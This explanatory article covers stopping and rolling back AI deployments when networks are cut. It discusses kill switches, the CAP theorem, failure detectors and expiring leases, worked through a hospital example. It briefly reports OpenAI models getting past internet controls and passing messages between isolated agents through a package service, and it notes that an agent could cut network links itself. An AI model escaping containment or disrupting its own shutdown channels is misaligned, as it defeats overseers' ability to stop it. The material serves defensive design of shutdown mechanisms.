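# Shutting down and rolling back AI systems when the network is cut

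## What has to be stopped, and what a network partition is

Shutting down an AI system means making a trained model stop producing output and making the software around it stop acting. Rolling it back means replacing the model with an earlier version. Operators nearly always do both remotely, by sending messages over a network to the machines that run the model, so both can fail if the messages do not arrive. When a break in the network cuts off machines that are still running, engineers call it a network partition. Designers of databases, aircraft and power grids had to deal with partitions long before language models existed, and many of the remedies come from their work.

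### The parts of a deployment

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produced by training. The file does nothing on its own. A server has to load it and then run it for each request, a step called inference. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

Operators start, stop, configure and update the servers through a control plane, a separate set of machines and links that may be in another building or country. If the control plane goes down, ordinary servers usually keep answering requests under the last instructions they received. Most engineers want this, so that a fault in the management software doesn't take down the whole service, but it also makes the service harder to stop.

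Many deployments also include agents, programs that call the model repeatedly and turn its output into actions, such as running code, sending a message or changing a record. An agent reaches other systems through interfaces called tools, and it holds credentials, the passwords or keys that make those systems accept its requests. The agent may run on a different machine from the model, and its work can continue after the model stops. If the model stops halfway through a task, a script that the agent launched earlier keeps running, and the agent's credentials stay valid until they expire or somebody withdraws them.

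### Four interventions, and who can carry them out

People often use the term AI "kill switch" for several different actions. Halting a model stops its servers from generating output. Revoking access leaves the model running but blocks particular callers, either from the model itself or from the databases and services its agents use. Isolating a model cuts its network connections, but it can keep computing as long as it has power. Model rollback replaces the current weights with older ones but does not undo what the newer model did.

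Which of these steps a party can take depends on what it controls. The developer trained the model, the deployer puts it to use, the host runs the machines, and a government may have legal power over all of them. The host can always halt or isolate the model, if necessary by unplugging the machines. The developer can halt it only where its own staff run the servers or the host has given them remote control. The developer can cut off access to the model by refusing calls or withdrawing a licence, while the deployer can cut off agents' access to its own databases by cancelling their credentials. Rollback requires control of the servers and a stored copy of the older weights, and a customer may control the servers without having that copy. Governments mostly order one of the others to act, except where an agency is itself the host.

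*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) is an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on the switches that US lawmakers have proposed to require. It calls whoever has technical control of a given switch the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. It also separates narrow interventions from broad ones. For example, a network operator can block one address or sever the connections among many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blocking an address or an account may be enough against a person misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without its deployer noticing may require several broad measures at once, with more damage to bystanders.

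They say that before ordering a shutdown, officials need to know where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Contacting the owner and verifying the shutdown both require a communication channel.

### Two stops over a working network

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. It went further than the order required because the order took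 effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

One customer, Willison (2026), published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the interface by which other programs call the model. The attempt just before 9:58 pm succeeded. The next, at 9:59 pm, failed with an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Anthropic probably spent much of that time reading the letter and deciding what to do, since the cut itself took effect for this account between one request and the next. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

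Anthropic had revoked access to Fable 5 but kept the weights, so it could put the model back into service the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported the return in *Fortune*.

The suspension's effect on customers' own software is harder to trace. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on what it calls the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, advises companies to look beyond direct logins to internal tools, autonomous agents and outside services that might still route requests to the suspended models. It also advises them to check fallback behaviour, meaning what a program does when its first choice of model is unavailable. An agent that fell back on Opus 4.8 that evening would have kept working, with the same credentials, after its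 original model was suspended.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a much faster mechanism for its own research. A central system tracks and stops jobs, and it halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to *Control Room*, the OpenAI page that introduces it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal use and release to outside customers separately, and it places this system under research.

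*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how a job is stopped. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests inference, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission to run, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as terminated. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the check relies on cached answers, which can be slightly out of date. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, adds that the check works even if a researcher didn't build a stop function into the program, because it sits in the inference layer. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while customer-facing services have their own procedures for taking a model down.

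Both stops depended on a working link and on custody of the machines, meaning physical and administrative control of those that store and run the weights. Every request to Fable 5 had to go to servers controlled by Anthropic or a cloud provider working with it. Refusing requests there affected all customers at once, and no customer had a copy of the weights to run instead. OpenAI's case is similar, except that the messages stay inside the company's own network.

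Control Room depends on the network link less than one might expect. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engines refuse all requests until it returns, 凤凰网 reports. Engineers call this fail-closed behaviour, meaning that an action is refused when the check that should authorise it cannot be completed. A severed cable to a healthy Control Room has much the same effect on an inference engine as a failed Control Room, so a cut would presumably stop the model too, once the cached permissions ran out. The model then needs the link to keep running, and no stop order has to arrive. Custody of the servers is still indispensable, because whoever administers them could remove the check. The drawback is that an outage in one management system halts every frontier research job in the company, which a laboratory can tolerate more easily than a hospital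 ward can.

Even with both a link and custody, a shutdown can fail if the mechanism is faulty. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### What a partition is and where partitions come from

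A network partition is a failure or deliberate cut that leaves parts of a system running but unable to exchange messages. A power failure that takes down all the servers is not a partition, because nothing is left running to stop. In a partial partition, some machines can still reach both sides while others cannot. For example, a control centre may lose contact with server A but not with server B, while B can still reach A. The operators may assume A has stopped when it is still exchanging work with B.

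Most partitions are accidents. A digger cuts a cable, or an engineer loads a faulty router configuration, and the break lasts until somebody finds and repairs it.

Attackers cause other partitions by jamming a radio link, flooding a connection with traffic, or breaking in and changing firewall rules. The important difference for shutdown is that attackers can time a partition for when operators most want to send an order, while an accident would coincide with an emergency only by chance. An AI agent with permission to change network settings could in principle do the same as an attacker.

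An air gap is a network partition that is meant to be permanent. Government agencies use air gaps to keep classified networks, including some that run Claude, apart from the internet. Anything sent in, such as an update or an order to stop, has to go through a controlled transfer or be carried in by hand. Whether a network is cut off depends on who is trying to reach it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind a restricted sandbox, a virtual machine and a barrier around the whole cluster, but that its control system is inside the barrier with the models. OpenAI can therefore reach the cluster, although the public cannot.

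Finally, operators may cut the network on purpose to stop or contain a system. This also blocks anything the operators send later, including the order to halt and the older version of the model. The cut may also be less complete than the operators believe. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security evaluation. 日本時事新聞 describes how they wrote files to an internal service for fetching software packages, using it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to have no contact, and reached the internet through the same service.

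### A hospital group with one link

As an example, a hospital group licenses a model from a supplier and runs it on its own 40 servers, ten at each of four sites. The supplier is the developer. The group is the deployer and host, so it has custody of the weights. Agents built on the model read clinical notes and write entries to the patient records system, using credentials that the group issued. One wide-area link joins the sites to the group's control centre and to the supplier. The records system runs inside the hospitals, so the agents can still write to it when that link is down.

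When the network is working, all four interventions are available. If the supplier discovers that the latest version sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, it can withdraw the licence for that version and ask the control centre to halt the model on all 40 servers. The control centre can also cancel the agents' credentials, isolate a site, or send out the previous version.

Response speed matters because the agents keep writing until they are stopped. If the agents on each server make a combined six entries a minute, the group's records gain 240 entries a minute. At that rate, they gain 140 entries during a 35-second halt like OpenAI's, and 66,720 during one that takes 4 hours and 38 minutes, the interval in Willison's log.

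If the link fails ten minutes before the supplier makes its discovery, no order from the supplier or the control centre can reach the servers. The agents can keep working, because the servers have power, the weights are on their disks, and the records system is on the same side of the break. Someone at each site could still switch off the right ten machines, but only if a person with the authority to do so hears of the problem, and the telephones may run over the same link.

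Other kinds of deployment divide the work differently. In the table, "link" means the connection from the developer to the machines that run the model. In a hosted service, this is the developer's connection to its own or rented data centres. Published weights are weights that anyone may download and run.

| Deployment | Halt the model | Revoke access | Isolate the model | Return to an earlier version |
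|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Link needed, unless the servers fail closed or staff on site act | Link needed | Staff on site can do it | Link needed |
| Isolated government cloud | Government operators, from inside | Government operators, from inside | Already isolated by design | From inside, if an earlier version is stored there |
| Customer's servers | Developer needs the link; customer can act on site | Developer needs the link to withdraw a licence; customer can cancel credentials on site | Customer can do it on site | Link needed, unless the customer kept an earlier version |
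| Published weights | Each holder, for its own copy only | Developer cannot do it, with or without a link | Each holder, for its own copy only | Each holder, for its own copy only |

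## Why a stop order cannot be guaranteed to arrive

When the hospital group's link fails, its control centre can keep sending the order to halt. But any protocol, even one with receipts and repeats, is limited in what it can do over a link that may lose messages. Computer scientists have known about these limits since the 1970s.

### The two generals

Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The database researcher Jim Gray formalised the puzzle in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) calls it the first distributed computing problem to be proved unsolvable.

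Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends back a receipt. When the receipt arrives, A knows the message got through, but B can't tell whether A received the receipt, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to confirm the receipt, but then A can't tell whether the confirmation arrived.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that when messengers can be lost, no number of messages is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack, even if every messenger happens to get through. Zero messages are not enough, because general B never hears of the plan. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack together or not at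 all, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

A stop order is an easier case than an attack, because a server that halts as soon as it receives the order needs only one message. If the server sends a receipt and it gets through, both sides know that the order arrived, but the server doesn't know that the control centre knows. Each further message adds at most one such level of knowledge. Halpern and Moses call the whole endless series common knowledge, and they show that no exchange over an unreliable link can produce it.

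The missing levels do no harm in a plain halt, but they matter when both sides have to change over together. Suppose a hospital site will halt the model only if the control centre has staff ready to take over the record-keeping, and the control centre will pull staff off other work only if the model is going to halt. This arrangement has the generals' problem, which no number of confirmations can solve. Having the server halt on the order alone is safer.

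The first message still has to get through. Sending it repeatedly works well against random losses. If a link drops one message in ten, independently, six copies will all be lost only once in a million tries. But repetition doesn't help if a digger has cut the cable, because every copy will be lost.

### One value on two sides of a cut

Instead of waiting for an order, a server could look up its permission before each action. The operators would store a single value, the answer to "may this system act?", and change it from "yes" to "no" when they wanted the system to stop. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved in 2002 that this has a limit too. Their result is known as the CAP theorem, after the initials of three properties:

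- Consistency: all copies of the value behave like a single copy, so a read that begins after a write has finished returns the new value or a later one.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine gets a response, although the theorem puts no limit on how long it may take.
- Partition tolerance: the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

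No system can have all three. Suppose a broken link separates the control centre from a hospital site, and every copy of the value is "yes". The control centre writes "no", and availability requires the write to finish. Later, an agent at the site asks whether it may act. The site has received nothing since the link broke, so its information is the same as if nobody had changed the value, in which case the right answer would be "yes". Availability requires the site to answer, so it answers "yes". But the write finished before the agent asked, so consistency required "no".

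During a partition, the site must either refuse to answer or risk answering from an outdated value. Gilbert and Lynch prove that this choice remains even if the machines have timers and every message either arrives within a known time or never does. Timers do allow a compromise in which the site asks the control centre, waits long enough for a round trip, and uses its own copy only if no reply comes. Its answers are then current whenever the link works. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a version in which outdated answers stop within a fixed time, but that time starts only when messages get through again, so a site cut off for a week can keep answering "yes" all week.

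A system can be both consistent and available while the link is working. Gilbert and Lynch's theorem forces a choice between the two only when the link is down, and it gives no rule for making that choice. Under the theorem, a site that answers "no" as a precaution while the true value is still "yes" is as inconsistent as one that answers "yes" after the operators have written "no". In the hospital, however, a wrong "no" sends nurses back to typing their own notes, while a wrong "yes" lets the agents go on confusing milligrams with micrograms.

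Database designers have often given up some consistency. According to the blog Aphyr, the designers of Amazon's Dynamo rejected traditional replicated databases because those databases could not handle partitions, and Yahoo's developers found that keeping one master copy of each record was too restrictive for many applications. OpenAI did the opposite with Control Room, which fails closed.

### What silence means

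Operators who can't send an order may still try to find out what the system is doing, usually through heartbeats, which are messages that each server sends at regular intervals to show that it is running and reachable. When the heartbeats stop, the control centre can't tell why from the silence alone. The server may have crashed, which leaves nothing to halt. The link may be down while the agents keep writing to patients' records. Somebody may have disabled the monitoring program, in which case the agents are also still writing but a stop order would get through. Or the network may just be slow.

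Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), start from the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from one that is only "very slow". If there is no upper limit on how long a message can take, no wait is long enough to be sure. They therefore allow failure detectors to make mistakes. Each machine has a failure detector module that lists the other machines it suspects have crashed, and it can later remove a machine from the list. They judge detectors on completeness, which means that detectors eventually suspect crashed machines permanently, and on accuracy, which limits false suspicions.

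In the simplest failure detector, every machine regularly sends an "I am alive" message. If one is overdue, the receiver adds the sender to its list of suspected failures. If the message arrives later, the receiver removes the sender and waits longer next time. Chandra and Toueg show that machines can reach agreement even if their detectors never stop making mistakes, provided the mistakes are limited in certain ways. With worse detectors, the machines may never reach a decision, but they don't reach conflicting ones.

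Their model assumes that every message eventually arrives, so a late heartbeat can correct a false suspicion that a machine has failed. During a partition, the heartbeat cannot arrive, and the mistake lasts as long as the link is down. The model also covers only machines that fail by halting, not a machine whose monitor somebody has switched off.

A shorter timeout detects failures sooner but causes more false alarms. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) proposed measuring both how fast a detector notices real failures and how well it avoids false alarms. Suppose each of the hospital group's 40 servers sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, for a total of 345,600 a day, and the network loses 1% of them at random. The control centre raises an alarm when a chosen number of heartbeats in a row from the same server are missing. The agents at each site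 together make one entry a second.

| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | Longest wait after a real cut | False alarms across the group | Entries a cut-off site makes before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | About 3,400 a day | 10 |
| 2 | 20 seconds | About 34 a day | 20 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | About one every three days | 30 |
| 4 | 40 seconds | About one every ten months | 40 |

Four missed heartbeats looks like the best threshold here, since each extra ten seconds adds ten entries and removes 99% of the false alarms. But real losses come in clusters. A router that takes 45 seconds to restart makes all ten servers at a site miss at least four heartbeats, and the control centre gets ten false alarms at once. The alarm alerts staff to the loss of contact but does not stop the servers. Whether the servers should then halt on their own is a separate decision.

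### Partitions in real software

The theorems matter in practice because partitions are not rare and even well-built software can fail during them. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) cites a survey of 597 unplanned outages of web and cloud services between 2009 and 2015, in which network incidents contributed to 15%, the second-largest category of causes. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri et al., 2018) summarises research which found that partitions in production networks can occur as often as once a week and take from tens of minutes to hours to repair.

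Their own study covers 136 software failures in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file systems, message queues and the schedulers that assign work to machines. They took 88 from public bug trackers, leaving out reports that developers had marked as minor, and 16 from published reports by the testing project Jepsen. They found the other 32 themselves with a tool that deliberately cuts connections. They excluded any failure that a simple crash could also trigger, so every case needed machines running on both sides of the break.

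The study classes 80% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning the system crashed or broke one of its own guarantees, for example by losing data. Its system-by-system count is slightly lower, at 104 of the 136, or 76%. In 90% of the failures the software gave the user no error or warning, and 21% left damage that remained after the network recovered. Cutting off a single machine was enough to cause 88% of them. Many of the faults were in how a group of machines elects a leader. The most common flaw there was having two leaders at once, because the isolated leader carries on while the majority elects another.

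These percentages describe serious bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so an operator can't use them to estimate how likely the next partition is to cause one. The sample is also old, and developers have presumably fixed many of the bugs since. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that software with spare copies of everything will handle a partition, because these systems had spare copies and their designers had planned for broken networks.

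Partial partitions caused 29% of the failures. One case in Hadoop MapReduce, a system for processing large amounts of data, closely resembles a failed shutdown. A resource manager assigns each job to a master process, which directs the worker machines. In this case, the link between the manager and a master breaks, but both can still reach the workers. The manager treats the master as crashed and starts a second one. The first master is still running, so it finishes the job and delivers its result, then the second delivers another. If the masters were AI agents entering prescriptions, both could enter the same one.

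*Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) followed this up in 13 systems. It too found the failures catastrophic and easy to trigger, and traced most of them to design flaws.

About 2% of the failures came from links that worked in only one direction. Alquraan and colleagues describe a server that couldn't receive messages but could still send heartbeats to its backup, so the backup never took over. This fault is especially bad for a stop order, because the server looks healthy to the control centre but can't receive the order. Operators can catch it by having each server send its heartbeat only in reply to a fresh query, which shows that messages are getting through both ways.

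### WannaCry's domain

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry spread across the world, encrypting the files on each computer it infected and demanding a ransom. It hit many parts of Britain's National Health Service. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, obtained a copy and ran it on an isolated test machine. His account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published under the name MalwareTech, describes how the program tried to contact a web domain that nobody had registered. Hutchins registered it as a matter of routine, having registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to count infections and look for ways to take over malicious networks.

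Seconds after the domain went live, another analyst wrote to ask for the sample but couldn't get it to run, and nobody yet understood why. Early that evening, one of Hutchins's employees read the code and concluded that registering the domain had triggered the encryption, while a researcher at another company concluded that registering it had stopped the encryption. Hutchins ran the program again and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on the test machine to keep it from reaching the domain, and the program encrypted everything.

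When WannaCry started, it tried to connect to the domain. It exited if the connection succeeded and otherwise kept running. Engineers call this fail-open behaviour, because the action goes ahead when the check cannot be completed. Hutchins thinks WannaCry's developers meant to detect the artificial networks that analysts use, in which every domain appears to exist. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions another theory, that they wanted a real kill switch.

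WannaCry's kill-switch domain protected only computers that could reach it. If a hospital had disconnected from the internet in response to the attack, its computers could not have received the stop signal, and any copy of WannaCry that started inside its network afterwards would have kept running. The signal also depended on Hutchins's servers, which came close to their maximum load on the first afternoon. It worked only on versions that checked that domain, and by 15 May a new sample was using a different one. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that Check Point registered the new domain and received about one connection a second in the hours that followed.

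### Facebook cut off from its own servers

Unlike WannaCry's operators, who had no say in the stop signal, Facebook owned all the equipment involved in its outage of 4 October 2021 and badly wanted to regain control of it. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to check the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the private network joining its data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a tool that should have blocked such a command had a bug. The company has not said what the command or the bug was. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman referred the magazine back to that explanation.

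An automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's name servers translate addresses such as facebook.com into the numbers that computers use. They were programmed to treat losing contact with the data centres as a sign that their own connection was faulty, and to withdraw the announcements that let the rest of the internet find them. This makes sense when one location has a problem. But the whole backbone was down, so every location withdrew its announcements at once, and the name servers became unreachable although they were still working.

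The engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and the loss of the name servers broke many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate route into the equipment for use when the main network fails, was also down. Staff lost email and internal messaging, and their badges no longer opened the office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). The company sent engineers to the data centres in person, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Facebook had regularly rehearsed losing a whole region but had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

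The outage lasted six hours according to Converge Digest and more than seven according to ThousandEyes, which measures networks from outside. In six hours without contact, the hospital group's agents would make 86,400 entries.

### Backup links

Installing a second link could, in theory, greatly reduce the time operators are cut off. If each link is down for 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and the two fail independently, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

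That calculation assumes the two links fail independently, which they may not. The two cables may run through the same duct, or their routers may share a power supply or receive the same faulty update. If 5% of the first link's downtime has a cause that also takes out the second, the group loses both for about 26 minutes a year, 50 times as long as if the failures were independent. Alquraan and colleagues note that several network devices often fail together, frequently because of system-wide upgrades and maintenance. Facebook lost its main route and its backup on the same day.

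The calculation fails against deliberate jamming, because the attacker chooses which messages to block and when. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum study such an opponent for the generals' problem, where both sides must act together. Randomness helps a little. In an algorithm by Varghese and Lynch, the two sides exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*. One side secretly rolls a die with *R* faces and includes the result in its messages. Each side counts how many levels of "I know that you know" it has reached, and acts only if its count is at least as high as the number rolled. The counts never differ by more than one, so a jammer who can't see the die has at most a 1 in *R* chance of making one side act without the other. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method does better in the same number of rounds. Ten rounds therefore leave a risk of up to 10%, and reducing that to 1% takes a hundred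 rounds.

If a jammer only wants the model to keep running, blocking every message from the start is enough, because neither side then acts on the order. The jammer does not need to get one side to act without the other.

Backup links are still worth paying for. They shorten accidental outages, and cutting a fibre, jamming a satellite link and disabling the telephones all at once takes an attacker more skill and money than cutting the fibre alone. But with any number of links, how long a cut-off server keeps working depends on how long the cut lasts. To set a limit in advance, the operators have to give the server a permission that expires unless they renew it.

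## Permission that expires unless it is renewed

Engineers call this kind of permission a lease. A server with a ten-minute lease may run the model for ten minutes and must then stop, unless the control centre has renewed the lease. To stop the server, the operators refuse the next renewal. The refusal doesn't have to reach the server, because a server that receives no reply stops too.

The name "lease" comes from Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989), a paper about shared files. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and the server had to prevent them from using a copy after somebody changed the original. It granted a lease with each copy, which gave the workstation "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". During the lease's term, ten seconds in the paper's example, the server needed the workstation's approval to change the file. If the server couldn't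 reach the workstation, it waited for the lease to expire and then made the change. A network cut could delay a change by one term at most, and nobody read an outdated file.

A machine with a zero-length lease must ask before every use, while one with an infinite lease keeps its permission until a message withdraws it. The designers of the Andrew file system tried both approaches. Their prototype checked so often that it overloaded the server. Their revised version relied on the server to announce changes, so a workstation that lost contact could work from outdated files until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what zero-length leases needed. The cached permissions in OpenAI's Control Room behave much like leases of up to 35 seconds.

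### Deriving the stop bound

The stop bound is the longest time a system can keep acting after the decision to stop it. Suppose a lease has term *L*, and the server counts the term from when it sent its renewal request. The control centre grants a renewal only after receiving the request, so the server sent its last successful request before the decision to stop. With a perfect clock, the lease would run out at most *L* after the decision.

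Real clocks drift. If the server's clock runs slow by at most a fraction *r*, it advances by at least 1 − *r* seconds in each real second, and it takes at most *L*/(1 − *r*) real seconds to count out the term. Halting the model and its agents then takes a further time *h*. The stop bound is therefore

*L*/(1 − *r*) + *h*.

With a ten-minute lease (*L* = 600 seconds), *r* = 0.0001 and *h* = 5 seconds, this comes to about 605 seconds. Clock drift adds only 0.06 seconds, even at this pessimistic rate. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the drift of ordinary quartz clocks at 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, which is a fifth of the rate assumed here.

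The starting point of the count matters more than clock drift. If the server counted from the arrival of the reply, a reply stuck in a queue for an hour would extend the permission by an hour. Since messages can take any length of time, the extension would have no upper limit.

The lease also partly solves the problem of a silent server. If the control centre refuses all renewals and waits 605 seconds, it can treat the server as stopped, whether or not it crashed, and nurses can safely take over the record-keeping. According to Gray and Cheriton, even a machine that has lost its lease records in a crash can do this if it remembers the longest term it ever granted and waits that long.

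In the hospital group's case, the link failed ten minutes before the supplier discovered that the model was confusing milligrams with micrograms. With ten-minute leases, the last servers would stop within about five seconds of the discovery, without anyone sending a stop order. Operators with a working link would still send a stop order, which is faster, and rely on the lease only if the order didn't arrive.

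### What a short lease costs

A lease that expires during a partition stops healthy servers as well as dangerous ones. Suppose the servers renew their ten-minute leases every minute, and retry every second or so if a renewal fails. When the link breaks, the latest renewal may be a minute old, so a server can count on only about nine more minutes. If the outage lasts longer, the agents halt even though nobody wanted them to.

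In general, a server with term *L* and renewal period *p* is sure to survive an outage of up to about *L* − *p*. Renewing more often therefore improves tolerance of outages without changing the maximum time needed to stop a server. It also adds little load, since the group's 40 servers would make 57,600 requests a day if each renewed every minute. But a server that renews every minute nearly always has at least nine minutes left when the operators decide to stop it, so most stops over a broken link take close to the maximum.

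The table applies this to one hospital site, where the agents make one entry a second. It assumes that the one-minute lease is renewed every ten seconds and the others every minute, with the same drift and halting time as before.

| Term | Stop bound | Entries the site can make before stopping | Outage the site is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 65 seconds | 65 | 50 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 5 seconds | 605 | 9 minutes |
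| 1 hour | 1 hour 5 seconds | 3,605 | 59 minutes |
| 8 hours | 8 hours 8 seconds | 28,808 | 7 hours 59 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 day 14 seconds | 86,414 | 23 hours 59 minutes |
| 7 days | 7 days 1 minute | About 605,000 | Just under 7 days |
| 30 days | 30 days 4 minutes | About 2.6 million | Just under 30 days |

Network repairs often take tens of minutes to hours, so a ten-minute lease would halt the agents in most serious outages. An eight-hour lease would keep them running through most, including one as long as Facebook's in 2021, but it could allow nearly 29,000 wrong entries at a single site. For agents that write to patients' records, the shorter lease is probably better, because after a longer one somebody might have to find and check thousands of wrong entries one by one.

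The group can set a different time limit for each permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes calculating each limit by dividing a fixed time by a weight for that permission. In its example, an agent's permission to read lasts 60 minutes, but its permission to write lasts only 20. A hospital could let cut-off agents keep reading and summarising notes for eight hours but end their permission to change the records after ten minutes.

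### What happened with web certificates

Engineers have been testing ways to withdraw permission on the web for decades. When a browser opens a secure page, the website presents a certificate. This is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site, so the authority needs a way to withdraw the certificate before it expires. It can't switch off the thief's computer, and the thief may control the victim's network connection and so be able to block notice of the withdrawal.

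Certificates used to last a year or more, and authorities relied on messages to withdraw them. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, a 2012 paper by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, described a serious weakness in this system. Authorities published lists of withdrawn certificates, called revocation lists, which browsers were supposed to download. Because the lists could grow to several megabytes, browsers kept old copies, which could miss recent withdrawals. More than 30% of withdrawals came within two days of a certificate's issue.

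The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser check whether a single certificate had been revoked. The browser had to wait for the answer before loading the page, and 91.7% of lookups took more than a tenth of a second. The answers could also be wrong, as when DigiNotar's OCSP service kept reporting certificates as good after attackers broke into the certificate authority.

Most importantly, browsers failed open. If a check got no answer, they accepted the certificate, usually without warning the user. Topalovic and colleagues explain why with the example of a traveller at an airport, who may have to pay on a local web page before getting internet access. The browser can't check that page's certificate until it has access. But failing open let an attacker on the network defeat the check by blocking it.

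Their alternative was a certificate that would last four days, and the website would fetch a new one every day. To withdraw it, the authority would stop issuing new ones. Browsers already blocked expired certificates, although users could click past the warning. If a daily fetch failed, the site would still have a few days to fix the problem. A thief could use a stolen key for up to four days, but OCSP had about the same weakness, because browsers typically kept its answers for a few days.

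In *Short-lived certs*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list, Markham (2014) compared a one-year certificate checked through OCSP with a three-day certificate that had no revocation check. An attacker with a bad one-year certificate could save a favourable OCSP answer and present it for the three days it was valid, so the risk was similar to that of a bad three-day certificate. The online check was in effect a three-day lease, but it required extra machinery and failed open.

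Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority by number of certificates according to the security researcher Helme, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since each query let the authority see which website somebody was visiting. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists, so withdrawal messages remain in use on the web.

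But certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets the industry's rules, decided to reduce the maximum from 398 days to 47 in stages. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to the certificate authority DigiCert. Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but subscribers can choose six-day ones (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). Ristić notes in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* that certificates lasting up to seven days can leave out revocation information. Clients then rely on expiry alone instead of a revocation message.

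Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* suggests renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life. That leaves 15 days to repair a fault if the certificate lasts 45 days, and two days if it lasts six. A ten-minute lease under the same rule would leave three minutes and 20 seconds, so short leases need more frequent renewal.

The web is good evidence that expiry works where messages fail, though its terms are much longer than most agents should have. A hospital site with a 47-day lease could make four million entries before it expired. The web also has an advantage that many AI deployments lack. The browser checks the expiry date, not the website, so a thief gains nothing by turning back the clock on the machine that holds the stolen key.

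### Leases for AI agents

Several designs from 2026 give AI agents leases that last minutes or seconds. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) puts the check inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. This environment holds the current rules on what an agent may do and blocks any output that breaks them. In the healthcare version, it has to confirm the rules with an outside authority every 60 seconds. If a partition lasts longer than that, the environment denies every action until contact returns.

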